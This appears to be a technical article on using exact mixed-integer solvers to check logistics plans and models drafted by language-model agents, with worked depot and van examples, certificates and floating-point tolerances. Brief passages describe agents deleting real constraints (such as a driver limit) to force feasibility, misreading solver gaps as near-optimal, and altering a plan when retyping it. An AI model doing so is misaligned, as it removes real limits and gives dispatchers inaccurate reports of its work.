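# Exact Mixed-Integer Solvers as Checkers of Logistics Plans Proposed by Language-Model Agents

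## What a mixed-integer solver proves about a plan

A mixed-integer solver is a program that takes a planning problem written as equations and inequalities, where some unknowns must be whole numbers, and searches for the values that give the lowest cost or highest profit. Freight companies, airlines and hospitals use these solvers to decide which van carries which order, which crew flies which leg and who works which night. Gurobi, a commercial product, is one of the best known. SCIP is an academic solver with public source code.

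Language-model agents now call these solvers. In such an agent, a language model picks each step and runs other software to carry it out. When a dispatcher types a request, the agent drafts either a plan (a concrete set of decisions, such as which order travels on which van) or a formal model (the variables, constraints, objective and data that the solver reads). It then calls the solver, which returns a status such as "optimal" or "feasible".

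Four things have to hold before a plan should be carried out: the plan has to fit the formal model, the solver's claim about the best possible cost has to be right, the model has to match the written task, and the task description has to match the world. The solver's mathematical argument covers only the first two, within a model that somebody else supplies. According to Gurobi's reference manual, users "must translate your optimization problem into mathematical programming form", and the software starts from there.

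### The formal model

A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints and a linear objective in which some variables must be whole numbers. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, write it this way:

minimize cᵀx, subject to Ax ≥ b, ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, and xᵢ ∈ ℤ for all i ∈ I

Here x is the list of decision variables, and c lists the cost per unit of each. Each row of A and the matching entry in b form one constraint. The lists ℓ and u give the variables' lower and upper bounds, and I lists the variables that must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no decision is a whole-number variable with bounds 0 and 1. A plan is feasible only relative to a stated formal model, all of whose constraints it must satisfy.

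The rest of this section uses a small invented example. A depot must move 14 pallets. A small van carries 3 pallets and costs €50 for the day, a large van carries 5 and costs €80, and the depot has only two large vans. With x small vans and y large ones, the model is to minimize 50x + 80y subject to 3x + 5y ≥ 14, x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, with x and y integers. Suppose an agent proposes two of each, for €260.

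### Branch and bound

Nearly all of today's competitive solvers are based on branch and bound. The method first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program, a much easier problem. This linear program is a relaxation, meaning a model that allows every plan the original problem allows, and perhaps others, and never overstates a plan's cost. Its cheapest solution therefore costs no more than the cheapest real plan. For the depot, that solution is 2 large vans and 1⅓ small ones, at €226.67. No real plan can cost less, so this figure is a first dual bound, a proved limit on the best possible objective value.

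Next the solver branches on a variable with a fractional value, here x = 1⅓, by splitting the problem into one subproblem with x ≤ 1 and another with x ≥ 2. This excludes the fractional point but keeps every whole-number plan. The solver then treats each subproblem as it treated the original.

- With x ≤ 1, the vans carry at most 3 + 10 = 13 pallets. Even the relaxation has no solution, so the solver discards the subproblem.
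- With x ≥ 2, the relaxation gives x = 2, y = 1.6 and a cost of €228. The solver branches again, on y.
- With x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1, the relaxation gives x = 3, y = 1 at €230. These are whole numbers, so this is a real plan, and the best one found so far. Solvers call it the incumbent.
- With x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, the relaxation already costs €260. Nothing in there can beat €230, so the solver prunes it, which means discarding it without further search.

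No subproblem remains, and €230 is optimal. The agent's plan was allowed and cost €30 too much.

Hoen and Gleixner point out that this procedure gives a correct result for any choice of branching variable and any order of subproblems, as long as it discards subproblems correctly. This matters for agents because a solver can use guesses, including a draft from a language model, to decide where to search. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong. However, a solver that rounds its arithmetic can discard a subproblem by mistake.

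### The gap, and runs that stop early

At any moment in the search the solver holds an incumbent and a dual bound. For a cost, the dual bound is the lowest relaxation value among the subproblems still open, or the incumbent's own cost if that is lower. The optimality gap is the distance between the two, and Gurobi's *Model Attributes* gives the relative form:

gap = |ObjBound − ObjVal| / |ObjVal|

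ObjVal is the incumbent's objective value and ObjBound is the dual bound. If the depot's run had stopped after the first split, with the agent's €260 plan as incumbent, the bound would have been €228 and the gap 32/260, or 12.3%. The true overspend is 30/260, or 11.5%. The gap is always an upper limit on the overspend, which may be much smaller or zero.

Solvers tighten the bound where they can. If the objective can only take whole values and the search has proved a bound of 1.5, Gurobi raises ObjBound to 2. Every cost in the depot is a multiple of €10, so by the same reasoning the first relaxation, at €226.67, already rules out any plan that costs less than €230.

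According to Gurobi's *MIPGap*, the solver stops and reports an optimal result once the gap falls below a setting, which is 0.0001 by default. A €1 million plan reported as optimal could therefore cost up to €100 more than the best possible plan. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* also qualifies the OPTIMAL status with the words "subject to tolerances", where a tolerance is the small violation that a floating-point solver accepts as zero.

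Many real runs stop before proving optimality. Gurobi (2026), announcing version 14.0 on 20 November, advertised that the new version finds good feasible plans sooner on models where solving to optimality is impractical. When a run hits its time limit, the incumbent is still a feasible plan, and the dual bound is still valid because the solver has either discarded each alternative or left it open with a known relaxation value. The gap between them is also valid, but the run has not proved that nothing better exists. If the run found no plan, the bound still holds, but failing to find one in 60 seconds does not prove that none exists. Gurobi advises users to check the solution quality attributes after an early stop if the status does not make feasibility evident.

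A program that relays a solver's numbers can misread them. Gurobi uses the name MIPGap both for the setting and for the gap achieved. In the support forum post *Why does MIPGap not give me the actual optimality gap?*, a user had set a two-minute limit and afterwards read the setting, 0.0001, while the log showed a different figure. An agent with the same bug would report every unfinished run as practically optimal. The ratio is also unusable when the incumbent's objective is 0, as it would be for a plan with no late deliveries in a model that counts them, because the manual then gives the gap as infinite. Reading ObjVal and ObjBound separately avoids both problems. A time limit also makes results hard to reproduce, because the solver gets less done on a busier machine. Gurobi offers a limit on "work" instead, a deterministic measure that is the same each time for the same model, hardware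 and settings.

### Checking, completing and bounding

People speak of a solver "checking" a plan, which runs together jobs of very different difficulty.

Checking a complete plan against a model takes only arithmetic. The agent's plan satisfies the constraints because 3·2 + 5·2 = 16, which is at least 14; y = 2, which is at most 2; and both values are whole. A short script can do this check without a solver, and the effort grows with the number of non-zero coefficients in the model.

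An agent might propose a partial plan that settles which orders go out today and leaves the routes to the solver. The solver then generally has to search to find out whether any choice of routes works. If it finds one, confirming it is easy, since the completed plan can be checked with the same arithmetic.

A single plan that costs €230 shows that the lowest possible cost is at most €230. Showing that it is at least €230 requires a proof that covers every possible plan, including those nobody has thought of. For this proof, the solver needs the whole tree of subproblems it discarded, which can be enormous.

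A standard textbook construction shows how large a branch-and-bound tree can get. Suppose there are 101 crates, each filling two pallet spaces, and the crates chosen for a ferry must fill exactly 101 spaces. This is impossible because any number of crates fills an even number of spaces. But plain branch and bound cannot discard a subproblem in which it has decided 50 crates or fewer, because the relaxation can still reach the total with fractions of the remaining crates. Every path through the tree must therefore decide at least 51 crates, which gives the tree at least 2⁵¹ ends, or over two million billion. Commercial solvers add techniques that solve this particular puzzle immediately, but the general difficulty remains. This is why a solver can confirm that a plan is feasible in milliseconds and still have a 5% optimality gap after running overnight.

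### Three ways to submit a plan

If the agent has a plan and the user has a model, the simplest check is the substitution just described. It shows whether the plan satisfies every constraint, lists any it breaks, and gives the plan's cost. It does not show whether a better plan exists.

The user can also fix variables by setting their lower and upper limits to the values in the plan. If every variable is fixed, "feasible" means the plan fits the model and "infeasible" means it does not, though direct substitution would show this with less computation. If only some are fixed, "infeasible" means that no values of the remaining variables give a feasible plan, and "optimal" means that the solver found the best values for them. The dual bound then covers only plans that share the fixed values, so it does not establish whether those values were good choices. For example, if the user fixes y = 2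 (two large vans) in the depot model, the solver returns x = 2 and €260 with status optimal and gap zero, but the plan still costs €30 more than necessary.

The user can also supply the plan as a starting solution and leave every variable free. If the plan is feasible, it can serve as the first incumbent, and the search then covers the full problem. The dual bound now applies to all alternatives, so the difference between the plan's cost and the bound is an upper limit on the overspend. The gap the solver reports may not measure this difference, because the solver may have found a better incumbent by the end of the run, and the gap is then calculated from that one. A start that breaks a constraint does not make the model infeasible, so the solver can discard it and still return "optimal" for a different plan. According to Gurobi's manual, if an agent submits several drafts as starts for a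 model with more than one objective, the solver uses only the first.

A sensible routine is to first substitute the plan's values into the model's constraints, which determines whether the plan is allowed. The solver can then run with the variables free, using the plan as a starting point, for as long as a better bound is worth the computing time.

### When no plan exists

An "infeasible" status is a claim about all possible plans, so, like a bound, it needs a proof. For linear constraints the proof can be very short. In the depot example, if only one driver is available for small vans, then x ≤ 1. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 3 and y ≤ 2 by 5 and adding the results gives 3x + 5y ≤ 13, but the task requires 14, so no plan is feasible. Anyone can check this without knowing how the solver found the multipliers 3 and 5.

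Such a list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. Gurobi can return one for an infeasible problem, along with a number called FarkasProof, the smallest amount by which any values within the variables' limits violate the combined inequality. For the depot, FarkasProof is 1, which is the one pallet left on the dock. The ferry puzzle's relaxation, which drops the whole-number requirements, has solutions, so no list of multipliers can refute the puzzle. Its proof has to be a tree with a small refutation at the end of each branch.

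A proof of infeasibility alone does not show a planner what to change, so solvers can also compute an irreducible infeasible subsystem, or IIS (Gurobi's documentation also uses "inconsistent"). The documentation for *GRBcomputeIIS* defines an IIS as an infeasible set of constraints and variable limits that becomes feasible if any one of them is removed. In the depot example, the set has three members: the 14 pallets, the limit of two large vans and the limit of one small van. The conflict would still be this small in a model with ten thousand other constraints on shifts and loading bays.

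The same page warns that a model may have several minimal sets and that the one returned may not be the smallest. The user manual for Gurobi's own AI agents is less precise and calls the IIS "the smallest subset", which could lead a reader to think that resolving one conflict resolves them all, when another may remain elsewhere in the model. Computing an IIS can also be slow. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* cautions that the mixed-integer version "can be quite expensive". If a run stops early, the set it returns may still contain unnecessary members, in which case the IISMinimal attribute is 0.

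The IIS also does not identify which constraint is wrong. The pallet count may be a typing error, or the driver limit may be a legal requirement, but an agent that has to "make it work" can delete either one and get a feasible model.

An earlier edition of Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists a separate code for models that the solver has proved to be "either infeasible or unbounded". In an unbounded model, the objective can improve without limit, which in logistics nearly always means that a constraint is missing. An agent that treats this code as plain infeasibility would relax the constraints even when the model is unbounded and probably needs another one.

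### Certifying algorithms

Everything so far assumes that the solver's output is right. A certifying algorithm reduces the need for that assumption by returning a certificate with its answer, data from which a simpler program can confirm the claim without trusting the solver. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, argue for certificates in a neighbouring field, optimization over yes-or-no variables under logical conditions. They cite numerous reports of solvers that returned infeasible solutions or wrongly claimed optimality. Proving the solver's own code correct would also address this, but in practice it tends to make the solver slower. With certificates, the solver stays fast and only the small checker has to be trusted. Certificates are well established for pure yes-or-no satisfiability problems, and the main tracks of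 the annual solver competition have required them for several years.

A feasible plan is its own certificate, since substitution confirms it. An infeasible linear model has its multipliers. The dual bound is the awkward one: ObjBound is a single number, and a second program can do nothing with a number except believe it. What would a certificate for it look like? For the depot, three lines prove that no plan costs less than €230:

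- If x ≤ 1, the vans carry at most 13 pallets, so no plan exists.
- If x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1, then 50x + 80y = (50/3)(3x + 5y) − (10/3)y ≥ 700/3 − 10/3 = 230.
- If x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, the cost is at least 100 + 160 = 260.

The cases cover every whole-number plan, and each line is simple arithmetic, so checking the proof doesn't require knowing how the solver found the split. Vandesande and colleagues prove optimality in a related way. After the solver finds a plan, the proof adds a constraint requiring a strictly lower cost and derives a contradiction.

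They write that checking should be efficient relative to the length of the proof. This qualification matters because a proof can be too long to be useful, as a certificate with 2⁵¹ cases would be. In their experiments, writing the proofs added little to the solving time on most problems, but checking them remained the harder part. Some mixed-integer solvers, including SCIP 10, can also write such certificates.

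### How agents reach a solver in 2026

An AI assistant usually connects to a solver through a tool server, a service that offers functions the assistant can call, commonly through a standard named the Model Context Protocol. On 19 November the project behind ojAlgo, an open-source Java library for optimization, announced a tool server for Claude, Codex and other assistants. ojAlgo's *Solve Optimisation Models from Your AI Assistant* (2026) uses the example of a workshop that makes chairs and tables. The assistant turns a three-sentence description into a short text file with an objective, one machine-hours constraint and two sales limits, submits it, and receives the state OPTIMAL, a profit of 7,700 and a plan for 100 chairs and 40 tables. The proof is trivial here because both quantities are at their sales limits. If the file breaks the format's rules, the server identifies the faulty line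 so that the assistant can fix it, but it does not flag a wrong number of machine hours in a well-formed file.

The free service accepts models of up to 1,000 variables or constraints and runs for up to 60 seconds. According to ojAlgo's description, it returns the state, the objective value and the variables. The description doesn't mention a dual bound, so an agent whose run ends early would have a plan without knowing how far it might be from optimal.

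Gurobi has a larger offering, the Intelligence Hub, which it launched in July 2026 as a set of AI agents built around the solver. The November manual from Gurobi (2026) describes three of the agents, including Gurobot, which answers support questions and writes code, and Explainer, which is still experimental. Explainer takes an infeasible model, computes the IIS and proposes repairs, using a routine that looks for the smallest changes to limits and right-hand sides that restore feasibility. In the manual, Gurobi asks users to say which constraints are physical or safety limits and which are preferences, because both have the same mathematical form.

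Modeler, generally available since October, asks the user questions one at a time and writes a specification with numbered constraints and test scenarios. It then generates a program and a set of tests from the specification, runs them, and revises the program until the tests pass or it finds a contradiction, which it returns to the user. The tests use small built-in data and short time limits. Passing them is evidence of how the model behaves on those scenarios, which Modeler helped write, and is a different kind of evidence from a dual bound.

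The Hub also has an experimental tool server, which runs on the user's machine and writes result files straight to disk because, Gurobi explains, the assistant might paraphrase or alter files passed back through it. An assistant can also alter a plan when retyping it into its final message, and the solver's proof then doesn't cover the plan the dispatcher sees. Substituting the retyped plan into the model would catch any alteration that violates a constraint or changes the cost.

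ojAlgo's announcement tells readers that when a solver returns OPTIMAL, "the result is a proven optimum". Gurobi's manual answers the question of whether its agents' output is guaranteed to be correct with "No", and tells users to verify it independently. There is no contradiction, since ojAlgo is describing the solver's work on a finished model and Gurobi is describing everything a language model writes around it.

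## One delivery plan checked against a correct model and three wrong ones

This invented example shows how useful a proven optimum is when the model behind it is wrong. One van can carry 10 units of weight. Four orders have to go out today, and any that don't go on the van go by courier.

| Order | Weight | Courier price | Price per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | €30 | €5.00 |
| 2 | 5 | €24 | €4.80 |
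| 3 | 5 | €24 | €4.80 |
| 4 | 4 | €16 | €4.00 |

Sending all four orders by courier would cost €94. The agent loads orders 1 and 4, which fill the van exactly, and pays the courier €48 for the other two. A person in a hurry might well reach the same plan by taking the order that saves the most per unit of weight, then adding whatever still fits.

In the formal model, xᵢ is 1 if order i goes on the van and 0 if it doesn't:

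minimize 94 − 30x₁ − 24x₂ − 24x₃ − 16x₄, subject to 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 4x₄ ≤ 10

### One price that proves the bound

If the solver may split orders, the cheapest load is all of order 1 and four fifths of order 2. This saves €49.20 and leaves a cost of €44.80, the first dual bound. The agent's plan costs €3.20 more than this bound, a gap of 6.7%.

Readers can check this figure without trusting the solver. If each unit of the van's capacity is valued at €4.80, order 1 uses €28.80 worth of capacity to save €30, a profit of €1.20. Orders 2 and 3 break even, and order 4 makes a loss. So no load, whether it splits orders or keeps them whole, can save more than the value of the capacity it uses plus €1.20. The van's full capacity is worth 10 × €4.80 = €48, so the savings are at most €49.20 and the cost is at least €44.80.

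Any nonnegative price gives a valid lower bound on the cost, though usually a weaker one. At €5 per unit, for example, the bound is only €44.

Branching does the rest. A solver would normally branch on order 2, the one it wanted to split, but by hand it is quicker to branch on order 1:

- If order 1 goes on the van, 4 units of capacity remain and only order 4 fits. The cost is at least €48.
- If order 1 stays off, its €1.20 profit drops out of the argument. The savings are at most €48, so the cost is at least €46.

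The bound is now €46, and loading orders 2 and 3 costs exactly that. The agent's plan costs €2 more than necessary, a gap of 4.2%.

### Three mistakes that the solver cannot see

Each of the three wrong models contains one error. The solver works correctly in every case and returns "optimal" with a gap of zero.

| Model | Load returned | Certified cost | What the dispatcher gets |
|---|---|---|---|
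| Correct | 2 and 3 | €46 | The best plan |
| Rule left out | 2 and 3 | €46 | A forbidden load |
| Capacity 9 | 4, with 2 or 3 | €54 | A safe load, €8 too expensive |
| Capacity 11 | 1, with 2 or 3 | €40 | An overloaded van |

For the first mistake, suppose order 2 is cleaning fluid, order 3 is food, and the company forbids carrying them together. The model should contain x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, but the agent left it out. Under the real rules the lowest possible cost is €48, so the agent's first draft was optimal. An agent that defers to the solver would replace it with a load the company forbids. The bound of €46 still holds, because no load within the weight limit costs less, including those that keep the food and the fluid apart.

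For the other two mistakes there is no such rule, and the van can carry 10 units. If somebody types 9, the solver rejects the agent's draft as too heavy, although it fits. It then certifies €54 as the lowest possible cost, although two feasible plans cost €46 and €48. The dispatcher can still load the van as instructed. If somebody types 11, the van leaves one unit overweight. The €40 figure is still a valid lower bound, but a loose one. Measured against it, the agent's plan could be as much as €8 too expensive, when it is actually €2 too expensive.

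The certified cost could not rise as the capacity rose. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) proves that raising a capacity never worsens the optimum if the capacity appears only as the upper limit of a single constraint. Tests can use this ordering to catch faulty models. The size of the change is harder to predict. Typing the capacity one unit too low raises the cost by €8, and typing it one unit too high lowers the cost by €6. Neither change matches the rate of €4.80 per unit of capacity, because whole orders don't fit exactly into the space that one unit adds or removes.

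### What carries over to the real task

The model with the missing rule and the model with capacity 11 are relaxations of the real task, so the solver's bound is also valid for the real task, but the plan may be infeasible there.

The model with capacity 9 is a restriction, since it allows only plans that the real task also allows. Any plan it accepts will therefore work, but its bound may be false, and so may a verdict of "infeasible". For example, if a customer insists that orders 1 and 4 travel on the company's own van, the capacity-9 model has no solution, even though the real van has room for both. By contrast, if a relaxation has no solution, the real task has none either.

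A model can also allow forbidden plans and exclude valid ones at the same time. Suppose order 4 is frozen and may not travel with order 2 or 3, but the model omits this rule and also wrongly sets the capacity to 9. The solver again certifies a cost of €54, this time for a forbidden load, while the true optimum is still €46. Neither the plan nor the bound is usable, and nothing in the solver's output distinguishes this run from the correct one.

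When a planner is unsure of a number, it can help to solve the model twice, with a low and a high value. If the van's capacity is between 9 and 11, solving with 9 gives a load that will certainly fit, at €54. Solving with 11 gives a minimum cost of €40, so the safe load is at most €14 too expensive, which is a wide but valid margin.

### Freight planners use both kinds on purpose

Freight network researchers have used this pair of guarantees for years. A carrier has to choose a route for each shipment and departure times for its trucks, and it saves money when shipments share a truck. A model with a copy of each terminal for every minute of the week would be enormous, so planners use coarser time steps and have to round the travel times.

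*The Continuous Time Service Network Design Problem* (Boland, Hewitt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a truck that leaves Chicago at 18:00 and takes about 95 minutes to reach Milwaukee, arriving around 19:35. A model with hourly steps must round the arrival to 19:00 or 20:00. If it rounds down, it lets the freight join a truck that leaves Milwaukee at 19:00, before the freight has arrived. If it rounds up, it rejects freight due at 19:45, even though that freight would arrive on time. Modelers usually round travel times and release times up and due times down. Every plan the model accepts then works in reality, so the model is a restriction.

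Boland and colleagues do the opposite. Their model contains only a few points in time, and each journey in it takes its true time or less. To prove that such a model is a relaxation, they take the best real plan and move each departure back to the latest time in the model that is no later than the real one. Since no journey in the model takes longer than in reality, every shipment still arrives before its next truck leaves. The same shipments share the same trucks at the same cost, so the model's optimal cost cannot be higher than that of the best real plan.

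If the plan it returns is impossible, their algorithm corrects at least one journey that was too short, adds the point in time this requires, and solves again. It stops when it can turn the model's plan into a real one at the same cost. That plan must be optimal, because its cost equals a valid lower bound. In tests, Boland and colleagues solved 97% of several hundred problems to proven optimality, in under 15 minutes on average. For the rest, the average gap after two hours was 2.5% or less.

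*Arc-Based Dynamic Discretization Discovery for Continuous-Time Service Network Design* (Helber, 2026) gives each connection its own list of departure times, which makes the models smaller and the search up to five times faster on some kinds of network. A toy problem in the paper shows the effect of underestimating travel times. Shipment 1 makes two journeys of two time units each. It can share a truck with shipment 2 on the first or with shipment 3 on the second, but not both, because if it waits for shipment 2 it finishes the first journey at time 4, and shipment 3 has to leave by time 3. With a fourth shipment that travels alone, the cheapest real plan needs four truck departures. A model that shortened the first journey to one time unit would let shipment 1 share both trucks, so it would count only three departures. Three is a correct lower bound, but the trucks could not carry out that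 plan in the real travel times. Helber therefore follows each relaxed solution with a repair step that looks for a real plan of the same cost.

All this depends on a proof that the simplified model is a relaxation. *Optimal Refinement in Dynamic Discretisation Discovery for Continuous-Time Service Network Design* (2026), which builds on a simplified version of Helber's model, states this as a lemma and gives its own proof. The proof is possible because the exact problem is written down, so the simplified model can be compared with it.

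### From certified excess to true excess

A model's costs can be wrong as well as its constraints. Let g(p) be the cost of plan p in the model, f(p) its true cost, and B the solver's dual bound. The certified excess, g(p) − B, is the most by which p's cost in the model can exceed the lowest possible cost there. The planner wants to know f(p) − f(q), where q is the best real plan, which nobody has found yet.

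Assume that the plan is truly feasible, that the model allows every truly allowed plan, and that model cost and true cost never differ by more than d on a truly allowed plan. Then:

1. f(p) ≤ g(p) + d, because p is truly allowed.
2. f(q) ≥ g(q) − d ≥ B − d, because the model allows q and B is a lower bound on every cost in the model.
3. Subtracting, f(p) − f(q) ≤ (g(p) − B) + 2d.

So the true excess is at most the certified excess plus 2d. The bound uses 2d because the model may both underestimate the cost of the chosen plan and overestimate the cost of the best alternative.

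Both can happen together in the van example. Suppose each courier price may be off by €1. The best load always carries two orders and leaves two for the courier, so d is €2 for the plans being compared. The agent's plan has a certified excess of €2, and the inequality allows a true excess of up to €6. If the courier really charges €25 each for orders 2 and 3, €29 for order 1 and €15 for order 4, the agent's plan costs €50 and the best one €44. The true excess is then exactly €6, so the inequality would not hold in general with a smaller multiple of d.

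A planner can often tighten this bound. Getting firm quotes for the orders that the plan sends by courier gives f(p) directly, which removes one d. If the model also never overstates a true cost, which is true of a relaxation by definition, the other d is removed too, and the true excess is at most f(p) − B.

Each assumption is necessary. In the capacity-9 model every cost is right, so d is zero and the certified excess of the returned plan is also zero, but its true excess is €8 because the model excludes the best real plan. With capacity 11, the assumptions hold for the agent's plan but not for the plan that overloads a van, so the latter's excess over the best real plan is meaningless.

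### Where d comes from

Sometimes d can be worked out in advance. For companies whose purchasing is too complicated to model in full, Geoffrion (1977), in *A priori error bounds for procurement commodity aggregation in logistics planning models*, proposed grouping the goods they buy, with limits on the resulting error. *Aggregation Error Bounds for a Class of Location Models* does something similar for choosing sites in cities, where there may be millions of delivery points and planners merge neighbouring ones.

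If the model measures total straight-line distance and moves a customer to the centre of a postcode area, the distance from that customer to any depot changes by at most the length of the move. Adding up all the moves gives d. With 1,000 customers moved by 200 metres each, d is at most 200 kilometres, and a plan that the solver certifies as optimal is at most 400 kilometres worse than the best one.

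In such cases the planner has the detailed data and chooses to simplify it, so the planner can measure the difference. When a language model misreads a tariff, no one has measured the difference. Finding d would mean comparing the prices it read with the correct ones, and a planner who had done that would just correct them. Even a correct tariff can go out of date before the van leaves.

### Why the inclusion is hard to establish

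The other assumption, that the model allows every truly allowed plan, would hold if language models only omitted constraints, but they also add ones the task doesn't have. *OptiMind* (2025) found recurring errors in optimization models written by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model. Some omitted capacity constraints, which enlarges the set of allowed plans. Some required whole numbers where the task allowed fractions, which shrinks it. Others swapped inflow and outflow in a network, which generally produces neither a relaxation nor a restriction.

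Published error counts don't show whether generated models more often have rules that are too loose or too tight. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) ranks "missing or incorrect constraints" as the most frequent error, but that label covers both. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a test on large optimization problems, constraint errors made up 39.1% of the error labels for Claude Opus 4.6, while programming errors were the largest group for the newer Claude Fable 5, at 32.0%. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 6,292 generated models and found variable errors in 1,126, about twice as many as had constraint errors. One of the paper's examples makes a whole-number count continuous, and another weakens "exactly two" to "at most two". Both are relaxations, but the paper catalogues many other errors.

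Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, measure missing constraints by recall, the share of the true constraints that the language model reproduced, and invented constraints by precision, the share of the generated constraints that are correct. On one aircraft assignment problem, a language model reproduced two of the four true constraints and added one that didn't belong, yet its optimization model had the right optimal value. Li and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. For some language models, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the right optimal value still contained an error. The same could happen in the van example. If the missing rule had concerned orders 1 and 2, which together weigh 11, too much for the van, the solver would have returned the correct €46, and nobody would have noticed the omission until the company bought a bigger van.

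It is easier to verify the bound than to verify every plan the model accepts. For the bound, it is enough to check that each constraint in the model is a real requirement and that no cost is overstated, because missing constraints don't make the bound invalid. To trust every accepted plan, a reviewer has to be certain that no constraint is missing, and there is no list of everything the model should contain. It is usually more practical to show the chosen plan to somebody who knows the loading bay.

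Language models now also propose constraints for relaxations, to raise the lower bound. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) states that the higher minimum is still a lower bound as long as every added constraint is valid, meaning that it excludes no truly allowed case. According to *Learning to Design Convex Relaxations for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), a second language model and human reviewers judge the proposed constraints in that system, and a mathematical proof then certifies the number. If the review misses an invalid constraint, the certified number may not be a true lower bound. The second paper argues that constraints generated this way need checking case by case, and proposes training a system to combine established kinds of relaxation instead, so that the bounds are valid by construction.

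Even a careful review of the constraints can miss an error, because a model also excludes every plan that its variables cannot describe. The van model has one variable per order and assumes a single trip. If the van is back by noon, the driver can deliver orders 1 and 4 in the morning and orders 2 and 3 in the afternoon, with a full load of 10 units each time. This leaves no orders for the courier, so the proved minimum of €46 in courier charges is wrong.

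## A floating-point solver rechecked in exact arithmetic

The depot and van examples used numbers small enough to check by hand. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 significant digits of each number. Even 0.1 can't be stored exactly, and (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Over millions of operations, these errors can add up until a plan that meets a constraint exactly appears to miss it by a billionth. Requiring constraints to hold exactly would therefore reject good plans, so solvers accept violations within a small tolerance. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), virtually all available mixed-integer solvers use floating-point arithmetic with tolerances.

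Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* gives these defaults, and Gurobi lists no change to them among the main features of version 14.0:

| Setting | Default | What the solver accepts |
|---|---|---|
| FeasibilityTol | 0.000001 | A constraint violated by up to this amount |
| IntFeasTol | 0.00001 | A "whole" number up to this far from a whole number |
| MIPGap | 0.0001 | A plan within 0.01% of the bound, reported as optimal |

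The first two are absolute amounts, so their meaning depends on the units. If a truck's limit is entered as 10 tonnes, a violation of 0.000001 is one gram. In a national freight model that uses millions of tonnes, the same violation is one tonne. SCIP instead divides the violation by the size of the numbers in the constraint when they are larger than 1.

Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* shows how much units can matter, using a linear program with 975 constraints. Multiplying or dividing its columns by random factors up to 1,000, which amounts to changing the units, left the optimal value at −4,497.28. With factors up to ten million, the solver printed the same value and a warning that the solution violated the model by 839,220. An agent that reads only the status and the objective value would miss this violation. With factors up to a hundred million, the solver reported almost instantly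 that the model was "infeasible or unbounded".

### A closed warehouse that ships ten units

Suppose a company can serve a customer who needs 10 units from a new warehouse, which costs €200,000 to open, or by courier for €5,000. In the model, y is 1 if the warehouse opens and 0 if it doesn't, and x is the number of units it ships. The modeler links them with a constant that is meant to be larger than any real shipment:

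x ≤ 1,000,000y

The relaxation can open a fraction of the warehouse. Shipping 10 units requires only y = 0.00001, which costs €2. The solver accepts this y as a whole number because it is within tolerance of zero, so the accepted solution ships 10 units from a closed warehouse. Gurobi's manual gives almost the same example, with 9.999 units, and calls the effect a "trickle flow".

This €2 plan becomes the incumbent, and the solver prunes the courier plan, which is the best feasible one, because it costs €5,000. The solver then reports an optimal solution with a gap of zero. The €2 is still a valid lower bound, since it came from a relaxation, but the €2 plan is impossible.

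In a model this small, the solver's preprocessing would probably derive a limit of 10 units on what can ever move, and would shrink the constant to match. A larger model may not contain enough information to derive such a limit, but the modeler often knows one. If the warehouse can handle at most 1,000 units, writing x ≤ 1,000y cuts the leak to 0.01 units. An indicator constraint states the rule directly, as "if y = 0, then x = 0". This needs no constant in the model, but often takes longer to solve.

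Lowering the integrality tolerance to its minimum, one billionth, would reduce the leak to 0.001 units. Gurobi warns that this often makes the solver much slower and has limited success. It recommends a setting called IntegralityFocus, which makes the solver look for plans that still work, or nearly work, after rounding. This setting slows the solver modestly and doesn't always succeed.

Users can also round the whole-number variables themselves, fix them, and solve again for the rest. With y fixed at 0, the warehouse can't ship the 10 units, which exposes the error. The rounding has to come first because the raw values x = 10 and y = 0.00001 satisfy x ≤ 1,000,000y exactly, so a checker that substitutes them and applies the solver's own integrality tolerance will pass the plan.

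### Rechecking every discarded subproblem

Rounding and substitution test the plan but not the bound. For a linear program with no whole-number variables, one set of dual values can show whether an answer is optimal. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) validates floating-point answers this way, using exact fractions. Mixed-integer models have no such simple check. Gurobi says in *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* that it is "unable to provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal".

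Hoen and Gleixner therefore rechecked the search itself. They ran SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver and inspected every leaf of the tree, meaning every subproblem that SCIP stopped splitting. They looked for four kinds of error:

| Error | SCIP's decision | What exact arithmetic shows |
|---|---|---|
| Solution error | Accepts a plan | After rounding, no values of the other variables make it feasible |
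| Bound error | Prunes a leaf as too expensive | The leaf's relaxation costs less than the incumbent |
| Gap error | Accepts a plan and stops searching the leaf | The plan is real, but the leaf's bound is lower than its cost |
| Infeasibility error | Declares a leaf infeasible | The leaf's relaxation has a solution |

In the depot example, pruning a subproblem whose exact bound was €229.99 would be a bound error, because the incumbent cost €230. The final answer could still be correct, because the discarded subproblem might contain no whole-number plan below €230, or the solver might later find a real plan cheap enough to justify the pruning. Hoen and Gleixner call a bound error weak if a later plan justifies the pruning and strong if none does. A solution error is weak if the leaf's relaxation has no exact solution, because closing the leaf then loses nothing.

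When all the errors are bound or gap errors, the recheck still gives an interval that must contain the true optimum. The interval runs from the lowest exact bound among the wrongly closed leaves to the cost of SCIP's plan.

### Repairing a rounded bound

Solving every leaf again in exact fractions would take far too long, so Hoen and Gleixner tried faster methods first. The most productive was safe bounding, which repairs the solver's rounded proof.

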